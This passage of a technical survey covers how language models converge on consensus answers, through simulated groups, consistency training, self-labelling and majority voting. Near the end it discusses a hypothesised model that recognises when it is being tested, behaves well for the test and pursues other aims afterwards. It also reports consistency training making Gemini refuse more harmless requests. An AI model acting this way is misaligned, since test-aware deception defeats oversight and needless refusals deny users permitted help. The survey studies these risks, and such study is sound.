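| The 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| All 100 groups, agents see each other's messages | 24% (raw record) | 87% | 100% |
| All 100 groups, messages hidden | | 31% | 91% |

In the matched groups, the gaps are 34 and 44 percentage points. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, which normally weakens a finding. However, a different correction, using only answers that people had submitted, gave almost the same gaps in 98 groups.

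The last row shows that in chat mode, most of the agreement depended on the agents reading each other's messages. Those messages also spread errors, raising the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer from 5% to 32%. In reasoning mode, the agents mostly agreed without discussion because each had solved the puzzle correctly. They had been assigned people's mistaken answers but did not keep them, which resembles the hyper-accuracy that Aher and colleagues found.

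Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The reasoning agents still agreed in 99% of groups, but 74% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer, so copies of one model can evidently share a mistake.

Discussions without a right answer may go differently. In a trial based on five classroom groups debating the use of AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students had. Five groups are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that simulated groups always agree too much.

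### Training on what people chose

Ordinary text records behaviour only indirectly, so a direct test of likelihood training would use people's actual answers. In an early test of this kind, Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on previous rounds of the Baltimore survey. The correlation for its ranking of the new questions by variance rose from 0.31 to 0.44. The model therefore became better at predicting which questions would divide people, but it still underestimated how much they would disagree.

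Gambling choices seem easier to learn. Liu and colleagues report that Binz and Schulz fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of gambles, and that it captured people's decisions about as well as specialised machine-learning models had. Training on the right data can therefore reduce the bias toward rational choices, so the bias is not built into language models.

To simulate people, a model must reproduce the correlations between their answers as well as the answers to each question. For example, someone who trusts strangers tends to trust the courts. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which neither fine-tuning nor instructions to play a particular person reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. It also cites a finding that models answer "too consistently". Real people combine opinions that don't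 obviously belong together, so a simulation that leaves out these combinations misrepresents the population even if every average is right.

Assistants are most like an average person in their mean survey answers and, in ChatGPT-4's case, personality scores. They are much less like one in generosity, factual knowledge and decisions about risk, where several models differ from the typical person in ways that many users would welcome. Their opinions are often closer to those of particular groups than to the public's. The most consistent difference is that assistants vary less than people do. This matters a great deal to a researcher who substitutes many copies of a model for human participants, but little to someone who wants advice from one assistant.

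## Training for consistency across questions

Disagreement is useful in a simulated population, but if an assistant gives two users opposite answers to the same factual question, at least one answer is wrong. The usual training objectives don't directly penalize this inconsistency because they score each answer separately.

Pres and colleagues illustrate this with two users who ask about MSG, a flavour enhancer. One says it is safe and just adds flavour, and the model agrees that it is totally safe. The other says it is harmful, and the model agrees that people should not eat too much of it. If training scored the two answers together, the model would score higher by telling the first user that eating too much still isn't good, and the second that research shows MSG to be safe. Both of these answers can be true, although they differ in emphasis.

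### A score for pairs of answers

Pres and colleagues propose measuring consistency by the average of

φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are related prompts and y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers to them. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. Another language model can do the judging. If L stands for an ordinary training objective, such as the average log probability of the training text, developers can add consistency to it in two ways:

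hard form: maximise L, subject to average φ = 0

soft form: maximise L + λ × average φ

The hard form forbids contradictions. Ordinary training can't easily enforce this, because φ jumps between two values instead of changing smoothly, so a developer would more likely discard contradictory answers as the model produces them. The soft form allows contradictions but penalises them in proportion to λ. Most existing work takes a simpler approach, sampling answers, keeping those that agree with each other, and fine-tuning the model on them.

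Suppose we apply the soft form to the 60/30/10 question, whose correct answer is C, and give the model two wordings of it. If the model copies the corpus shares both times, its two answers disagree 54% of the time, so the average φ is −0.54. With λ at 3, the total penalty is 0.90 + 1.62 = 2.52.

| Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Likelihood penalty | Inconsistency penalty (λ = 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
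| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.85 | 0.12 | 1.97 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 4.15 | 0.12 | 4.27 |

A model now gets a lower total penalty by being nearly certain of A than by copying the corpus frequencies. The inconsistency penalty is the same for A and C, but the likelihood penalty is lower for A, the popular mistake. In this case, training for consistency produces the bias toward consensus that critics attribute to likelihood training.

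### What should change and what should not

The MSG example requires *invariance*, which means the answer should stay the same when the prompt changes, because the user's opinion of MSG doesn't affect whether it is safe. The answer should also stay the same when a question is reworded, or when the user's apparent gender or income changes but doesn't matter to the task.

Other changes should affect the answer in a predictable way, a property called *equivariance*. Pres and colleagues imagine teaching a model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then reject statements that conflict with this, such as that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Meiji was not actually the last emperor, so the example unintentionally illustrates that a model that updates its other answers to match a new claim will do so even if the claim is false.

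Their formal rule for this case is also too strict. It requires a model to call one of two contradictory statements true and the other false, but both can be false, as with the claims that Darwin was born in Paris and that he was born in Rome.

A model can be consistent in this sense and still give different users different answers. Pres and colleagues also describe a rule for questions of value, under which a model answers users with the same stated preferences alike and does not impose one group's values on another. They suggest this rule could help detect models that collapse to an "average" policy. A developer would still have to decide which questions are about values and which are about facts.

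Pres and colleagues wrote this as a position paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, and it reports no experiments. The evidence comes from narrower methods that fit the same pattern, some of which are older.

### Ignoring the user's opinion

The most direct test concerns sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer multiple-choice questions with no opinion in the prompt. They then added a user's preference for a wrong option and fine-tuned the model to give its original answer anyway. This is ordinary likelihood training on the model's own answers. A variant trains the model's internal activations to stay the same when the opinion is added.

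The models were tested on MMLU, a broad exam not part of the training. The table gives the share of questions on which a model did not choose the wrong option the user suggested.

| Model | Before training | Trained on its own answers | Trained on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
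| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The gains are substantial for the Gemma models and small for Gemini, which had less room to improve. After Gemini was trained on its own answers, its accuracy on the unmodified exam fell only slightly, from 90.3% to 89.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, lowered its accuracy to 66.4%.

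This method trains the model to give the same answer it gives when nobody has voiced an opinion. If that answer is the ostrich myth, the model learns to repeat it even to a user who doubts it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes good behaviour on the plain prompt, and warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. In their experiments on harmful requests, similar training made Gemini refuse more harmless ones. On one test, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. A user's opinion can also be evidence, for example when the user is a zoologist.

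### Training on what follows from a statement

Likelihood training raises the probability of the statements in the corpus, but not necessarily of what follows from them. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap by having Llama-2-7B reason about its own statements and then training it on the results.

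The model writes a seed statement, then further statements that follow from the seed or contradict it. It estimates the probability that each one is true. A program goes through every way of labelling the statements true or false, multiplies the estimates to score each labelling, and picks the most probable one that contains no contradiction. The model is then fine-tuned on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, it also learns to mark the others as false.

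Suppose the seed is that frightened ostriches bury their heads, and the model gives this a 60% chance of being true. It gives 20% to a consequence, that a frightened ostrich stays where it is, and 70% to a contradictory statement, that it runs away. If the seed is true, the consequence must be true and the contradictory statement false, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3.6%. If the seed is false, the most probable labelling makes the consequence false and the contradictory statement true, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 22.4%. The program therefore labels the myth false, although the model rated it more likely true than false when considering it alone.

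But if the model initially gives the myth a 95% probability, the figures become 5.7% and 2.8%. The program then keeps the myth and rejects the true statement that ostriches run away. The method corrects weakly held errors that conflict with better-supported statements, but it can entrench strongly held ones.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and things. Accuracy rose from 71.7% with a short prompt to 83.5% after training without human labels. However, fine-tuning only on the seeds that the model rated as likely already gave 80.0%, and the 3.5-point difference is within the variation between runs. The consistency step looks more useful in another comparison, where skipping it and keeping all the generated statements reduced accuracy to 77.5%.

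They also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actor Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The last column of the table follows from the accuracy figures they report.

| Training | Both claims judged correctly | Both called true | Both called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, short prompt only | 36.8% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| Seeds only | 47.6% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
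| Seeds and contradictory statements | 47.6% | 12.0% | 36.8% |
| Full method | 49.6% | 19.2% | 27.6% |

Akyürek and colleagues emphasise that the model called both claims in a pair true much less often after training. But part of this improvement came from the model calling more claims false. Adding contradictory statements to the seeds removed the most contradictions but didn't raise the share of pairs that the model got right.

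The clearest gain was on a different problem, answering questions that reverse a learned statement. Models that learn from "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often can't say who Karen Lawrence's child is. After ordinary fine-tuning on such statements, the model answered 2.2% of the reversed questions correctly. After training on the consequences as well, it answered 48.3% correctly, while its accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. Gains were much smaller on two other sets of reversed questions, from 3.0% to 15.7% and from 3.7% to 10.7%. The training text already contained the information needed to answer the reversed questions, but likelihood training had not extracted it.

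Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method must help under two conditions. The model must answer the related seed questions correctly with probability at least *p*, and seeing a correct seed answer must multiply its chance of answering the new question correctly by at least 1/*p*. Suppose that chance starts at 40%. If seed answers are right 80% of the time, seeing a correct one must raise the chance to at least 50%. If they are right only 30% of the time, it would have to raise the chance to 133%, which is impossible. The guarantee therefore covers topics the model already mostly understands, but not topics on which it shares a widespread misconception.

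### Letting a model label its own examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and replaced human labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of true/false labels with the highest score on

score = α Σ ln P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when a base model can predict each label from the other labels. The second part uses simple rules, for example that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

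Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. The program starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape from a bad start, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

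Wen and colleagues explain the two parts with two pairs of statements about harmlessness. In the first pair, one statement is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Logically, exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The model's understanding of "harmless" narrows these to one, because approval of honesty and approval of correct code predict each other.

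They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with the same models trained on other labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The TruthfulQA result matters most here, because Lin and colleagues built that test from popular mistakes. If a model's most coherent view of the world were the popular one, its own labels should have done badly. The gender task is also evidence that models aren't limited to ordinary human ability, since the people Wen and colleagues recruited guessed right only 60% of the time. On a fourth task, judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, the model's own labels gave 68.0% and human annotators'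 labels gave 65.5%.

TruthfulQA had been public for years, so the Llama models' training data may include its answers. Wen and colleagues can't rule this out, because that data is not public. They point to another experiment, in which they used private data to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4 without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

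The method can only find a distinction that is already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, as they had expected. The problem is harder when the data contain a more prominent distinction than the one between true and false. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that an earlier unsupervised method could pick up the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the truth.

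Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on this problem. One of their datasets consists of political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. When a character in a mathematics problem agreed with one of the solutions, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Methods that did well on mathematics were about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as they were on mathematics.

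Canavan and colleagues had a model repeatedly relabel examples after seeing its earlier labels. This method is related to Internal Coherence Maximization, which they did not test, but takes less compute. They ran most of these tests on a model with 8 billion parameters. Despite these limits, their results weaken the case for trusting a coherent set of labels where nobody can check them. The political left and right each have a coherent set of opinions, so a method that rewards coherence could produce either set, even when the goal is to find the truth.

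The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a partial defence. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to its behaviour across contexts, so the most coherent behaviour also has the shortest description under that model. Preferring short descriptions is a standard protection against fitting noise, and a pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that generated the data. This argument resembles the compression account of why models might favour the truth, and it has the same weakness, which is that if the data are human text, the process that generated them includes misconceptions that many writers share.

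### What models write and what they accept

A model can also be inconsistent about a single answer, generating it and then rejecting it when asked whether it is correct. Training could bring generation and checking closer together, but they should not match perfectly. A model asked for an example of a noble gas will generate "helium" far more often than "oganesson", but it should rate both as correct when asked to check them.

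Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for how common an answer is before they compare the two judgements. Their adjusted score is

ln P(answer | asked for a correct answer) − ln P(answer | asked for an incorrect answer)

Suppose a model outputs "helium" 50% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 1% of the time when asked for something that is *not* one. For "oganesson" the figures are 0.1% and 0.002%. The ratio is 50 in both cases, so the two answers get the same adjusted score even though the model outputs "helium" 500 times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues derive this correction for an ideal agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong. The exact formula contains a further factor that they can't measure and assume to be close to 1. A simpler version subtracts the log probability of the answer when no question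 is asked.

This is close to the distinction between plausibility and correctness. The simpler correction helps even without training. On an instruction-following test, it raised the probability that a random correct answer scored above a random incorrect one from 57.5% to 81.0% for Gemma 2 9B.

They then trained models so that the adjusted score ranked answers in the same order as the models' own judgements of correctness. On programming problems, the correlation between the score and the judgements rose from 0.22 to 0.76 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. The probability of ranking a correct program above an incorrect one rose from 72.9% to 94.2%. With the correction left out of training, it rose only to 87.9%. But for a smaller Qwen model, plain supervised fine-tuning gave better rankings (94.1%, compared with 88.9% for the best version of the new method).

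Some of the training examples carried correctness labels, so consistency alone did not produce these gains. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested how models rank a fixed list of answers, but they don't show that the most probable answer improves. If a model both writes and accepts a popular myth, the two judgements already agree, so the method has nothing to correct.

### Predictable changes of mind

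Consistency also applies to a model's beliefs before and after it reasons. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely may end up at 90% or 40% after more thought, but shouldn't expect to move in a particular direction (statisticians call this the martingale property). Anyone who expected to end up higher would have reason to raise the estimate immediately.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a test that needs no correct answers. They fit a straight line to many questions:

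change in belief = M × initial belief + constant + error

A second model reads the first model's reasoning and estimates how strongly each step expresses a belief. M measures how much the change in belief at each step depends on the belief before it, and it should be zero. If M is positive, the model tends to become more confident in claims it already found likely and less confident in the others, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. GPT-4o's M is 0.067 on questions from a debating forum, which means that a claim starting at 90% gains about 5 percentage points per step relative to one starting at 10%.

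M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic when models reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on scientific papers and 0.103 for the debating forum. A prompt asking for critical thinking barely changed the overall average (0.072, compared with 0.075 with no prompt). In forecasting, predictions were less accurate in settings where M was further from zero. For scientific papers, He and colleagues could not show the same link, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to judge accuracy by.

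A positive M can reflect good reasoning, which should move a model's estimates towards 0 or 1 if they start out too cautious. A model that never revises its estimates gets a perfect score of zero, however wrong they are. He et al. propose using M as a training objective but have not tried it. Without a measure of accuracy alongside M, such training could teach models not to revise their estimates.

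### Whether a coherent set of beliefs is likely to be true

All these methods face the objection that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. Philosophers usually discuss this objection using the example of witnesses, whom we tend to believe if their stories fit together and they have not spoken to each other. Luc Bovens, Stephan Hartmann and Erik Olsson are known for impossibility results on whether such coherence indicates truth, and a small calculation shows how such a result can arise.

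Take two sets of three statements. In both, there is a 10% chance beforehand that all three statements are true. In the loose set, exactly two statements are false the rest of the time. The tight set has a 70% chance that all three are false and a 20% chance that exactly one is, so its statements stand or fall together 80% of the time. Now three independent witnesses each vouch for one statement. Let *t* be the probability that a witness vouches for a false statement, divided by the probability of vouching for a true one. The chance that all three statements are true is then

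a₀ / (a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³)

where a₀ is the chance beforehand that none is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on.

| Witnesses | Loose set all true | Tight set all true |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable (*t* = 0.1) | 92% | 83% |
| Unreliable (*t* = 0.6) | 24% | 27% |

The loose set is more likely to be true than the tight set if the witnesses are reliable, but less likely if they are unreliable. The statements are the same in both rows, so a measure of coherence based only on how they fit together must rank the two sets the same way in each row. It is therefore wrong in one of them. The order can reverse only with at least three statements. The example also gives both sets the same initial probability and assumes that the witnesses are independent and more likely to vouch for truths than for falsehoods.

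A language model meets these conditions poorly. Its answers come from the same parameters and largely the same text, so they are not independent. If it is no more likely to assert truths than falsehoods on some topic, *t* is 1 and agreement among its answers adds no evidence. Krestnikov's small models, for example, showed no preference for correct mathematics when the errors in their training text followed one coherent rule.

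Consistency can still help, but the objection shows that any gain in truth has to come from true beliefs that the model already holds and that conflict with its false ones. For example, suppose developers require a model to answer the familiar question the same way in general text and in specialist textbooks. If the two kinds of text count equally, putting 98% on C, the experts' answer, has a lower average penalty than putting 98% on A (2.31 nats against 3.12), so the model learns to give the experts' answer in ordinary conversation too.

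But training selects C only if textbooks have at least 37% of the weight. With the one-in-a-thousand weight they had in the corpus, it selects A everywhere, and the model can no longer answer correctly even in a textbook. Likelihood training alone would have kept both answers, each in its own setting. Developers therefore need a way to give reliable sources more weight than their share of the text before they train for consistency.

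### Empty answers and a stable self

A model can avoid contradicting itself by saying very little. Pres and colleagues expect that some models trained only for consistency would settle on overly cautious answers. They suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point.

The experiments support both the worry and the reply. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule against contradictions from the reply-comparison task, their program almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. That one simple rule was enough to prevent this. In Akyürek and colleagues' tests, the model called both claims in a pair false more often, but it also judged more pairs correctly. Pres and colleagues leave open how consistent a model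 can be before it becomes harmfully rigid.

They also worry that a very consistent model might have to learn a model of itself. They want a model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour too, so that a model that claims 70% accuracy in mathematics gets about 70% of the problems right. A model could store thousands of separate facts of this kind, but a single representation of what it is and how it tends to act would be more compact. With such a representation, it might recognise when developers are testing it, behave well for the test, and pursue other aims afterwards.

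Pres and colleagues reply that consistency should make a model easier to oversee, because one trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report that it intends to deceive. They mention one earlier case in which a model reported its own misalignment. They also expect deception to become harder to sustain as the consistency checks cover more situations.

This reply holds only if developers check the model's descriptions of itself against its behaviour in the situations that matter. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, and describes itself as well behaved, is consistent in everything its developers see. Pres and colleagues accept that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty, and they recommend continuing to test separately for deception and for awareness of being tested. None of the consistency-training experiments described here checked for a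 self-model, so both the worry and the reply remain untested.

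## Using agreement among answers as a sign of truth

Consistency training, as Pres and colleagues describe it, compares a model's answers to different questions. Majority voting is a simpler method that samples many answers to the same question and keeps the most frequent one. It needs no answer key and often works well on mathematics problems, but it selects the correct answer only if the model gives that answer more often than any single wrong one.

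### Many routes to one answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem, discarded the reasoning and counted the final answers. They expected correct solutions to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differed, and faulty solutions to reach different wrong answers.

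On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote among sampled answers. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Voting adds up the probability of every line of reasoning that leads to an answer:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning, answer)

A search for the most probable full text compares single terms of this sum, so it can pick an answer with one very probable derivation over an answer with a thousand less probable derivations that add up to far more. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability of its full text, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 59.9%, presumably because a few probable texts outweighed all the others.

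*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) turns this idea into a sampling method. The method raises the probability of each answer to a power and rescales, whereas power sampling does this to the probability of each full text. As the power grows, the result approaches a majority vote.

The two methods can favour different answers. In the earlier example with twelve phrasings of A, six of B and one of C, power sampling with an exponent of 4 made C the most common answer. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's phrasings before applying the same exponent gives A 94% of the time and C less than 0.1% of the time. This removes the advantage of a stock phrasing, but it also strengthens whichever answer has the highest total.

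Arzhantsev and colleagues sample several lines of reasoning and then write a single answer, favouring tokens that are probable after all of them. The method also works for programs, which are hard to vote on because two correct programs seldom match exactly. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval+) | Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) |
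|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 70.9% | 84.3% | 26.6% |
| Majority vote, 32 samples | 84.8% | 88.4% | 27.4% |
| Sharpened answer totals, 32 lines of reasoning | 84.0% | 92.7% | 30.3% |

Power sampling did no better than ordinary sampling on the mathematics problems, though it helped with programming.

### When the most frequent answer is right

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of 101 people independently has a probability *p* of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

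Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote with less than half the votes. In the earlier question, where 30% of answers are correct and seven mistakes get 10% each, a vote among 101 samples picks the correct answer more than 99% of the time. If the model instead answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and the correct answer C 10%, the vote picks A more than 99.9% of the time. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a general proof that voting converges on the model's most frequent answer, so it converges on the correct answer only when that is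 also the most frequent one.

The number of samples needed depends on how far the leading answer is ahead. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, propose a rule for when to stop sampling, which needs roughly

2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

samples, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading answers and ε is the accepted risk of picking the wrong leader. For A and B, with a risk of 5%, that is about 60 samples. If A had 46% and B 44%, it would be about 13,500. The resulting certificate guarantees that A is the model's favourite answer, which is no guarantee that A is correct.

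*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer narrowly lost the vote. Llama 3.1 8B, when asked 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*, answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the real author, 42 times.

They trained a small program to choose among the sampled answers, using clues such as an answer's length and how similar the reasoning behind it was. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure topics, it did better with 18 samples than voting did with 99. However, the program learned from questions with known answers, so it used more than the model's agreement with itself.

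### Errors that samples and models share

Condorcet's calculation assumes that voters make mistakes independently of one another. Samples from the same model are separate random draws, but they all use the same learned probabilities, so if the model gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well voting will work.

The table shows four imaginary models that answer two-option questions. Each is right 60% of the time on average.

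| How often the model is right | Accuracy of a vote of 101 samples |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time on every question | 98% |
| 80% on two thirds of the questions, 20% on the rest | 67% |
| Always on 60% of the questions, never on the rest | 60% |
| Always on a third of the questions, 40% on the rest | 35% |

In the last row, a single sampled answer is usually right, but the answer chosen by voting is usually wrong. Taking more samples would make voting slightly less accurate.

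*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats across samples. These errors remain as common or become more common as models get larger. All four of the error-detection methods tested did poorly on them, including methods that don't rely on agreement between samples. Using a second model to help detect them worked better.

Voting across different models helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of such questions in one collection of test results, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. When models were wrong, the more accurate ones were more likely to agree on the same wrong answer. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because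 accurate models would then agree on answers that are right but marked wrong.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models and finds that on 5.2% of the problems in MATH-500, every model tested was wrong. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore score above 94.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 questions. This is only weak evidence that some model could solve each question, because each has four answer options, and at least one of 52 models guessing at random would almost always be right.

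Letting models communicate doesn't remove shared errors either. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of some small models became confident in false claims, and changing which models could communicate made little difference to the group's conclusion.

Voting also corrects fewer errors when a model is already nearly always right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that voting over 20 samples raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by only 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. That gain is one question out of the 250 tested. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times the compute.

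Loo considers this wasteful, and for most users it probably is. But the extra samples removed four fifths of the remaining errors, which could make them worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences. Loo also had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, and both tests were too easy for these models. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much a strong model gains from voting on problems it often gets wrong.

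A single model's 98% also seems inconsistent with the finding that every model tested failed on 5.2% of MATH-500. The two studies may have used different models or marked answers differently.

### Training a model on its own majority

Voting multiplies the cost of every answer. Developers can avoid this by training a model to give the majority's answer the first time.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used agreement among answers to choose examples for preference tuning. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions. A solution with the most common answer became the preferred example, and one with the least common answer became the rejected example. In the first round, they dropped problems on which fewer than half of the solutions agreed. They gave pairs more weight in training when the gap in votes between the two answers was larger.

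They compared Llama 3 8B trained this way with the same model trained on correct answers.

| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, one answer | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Before training, vote of eight | 51.8% | 18.2% |
| After two rounds on its own majority, one answer | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| After two rounds on correct answers, one answer | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Training on the majority answer did almost as well as training on correct answers, and one answer from the trained model was more accurate than a majority vote among eight from the original. Accuracy also depended on the share of votes required. In the first round on MATH, which is harder than GSM8K, it was 15.4% with a cut-off of 10%, 17.4% with 50%, and 14.8% with 70%. The 70% cut-off left fewer than 700 training pairs.

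Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), used reinforcement learning instead, and trained the model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if it gives the majority's answer and 0 otherwise. As the model improves, the majority answers it learns from can improve too.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest. One would expect this pattern if the method depends on what the model already knows.

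Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to improve the majority answer through discussion. Three copies of a model solve a problem, read each other's reasoning and answer again. Preference tuning then trains the model to favour solutions that agree with the final majority. Llama 8B, answering alone, improved from 22.9% to 46.0% on MATH. Solutions were limited to 256 tokens, so some of the gain came from learning to finish within the limit, but the models also improved when tested without it.

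They compared this with simpler ways of using a majority. The table shows changes in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points.

| Source of the majority and training method | Qwen 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, reinforcement learning | +24.5 | −22.3 | −13.5 |
| Separate answers, preference tuning | +15.9 | +1.6 | +12.9 |
| Answers after discussion, preference tuning | +23.8 | +3.7 | +18.2 |

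Samanta and colleagues emphasise the benefit of discussion. For the Llama models, though, switching to preference tuning accounted for most of the difference between the first and last rows. The first row also gives reason not to generalise from Qwen models, which much of this research uses.

### Why wrong labels often do little harm

Before training, the majority answer of Zuo and colleagues' model was correct on only 37% of the AIME problems. They explain the success of training partly by what they call a lucky hit, in which a wrong answer correctly earns 0 because it differs from a majority answer that is also wrong. The model's wrong answers varied so much that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all its answers, and 92% of the rewards were correct.

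Fewer rewards are correct in the A, B, C question. With A as the label, A wrongly earns 1 and C wrongly earns 0. Only B's reward is correct, so 30% of the rewards are correct. Even the 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are, because many of the correct ones only give 0 to one wrong answer while a different wrong answer earns 1.

This doesn't explain how a model can end up better than the majority it started from. Before training, a vote of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.4% on MATH-500, while single answers scored 83.4% after training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation based on how training combines many problems.

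Each problem pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and training follows the sum of these pushes. A hundred pushes of length 1 in unrelated directions add up to a length of about 10, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a length of 100. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from wrong majority answers pointed in nearly unrelated directions, while the pushes from correct labels were partly aligned. In a large batch, the errors therefore mostly cancel.

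In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because each problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct labels also left the direction of training intact, but reversing the same share by a single rule based on solution length ruined it.

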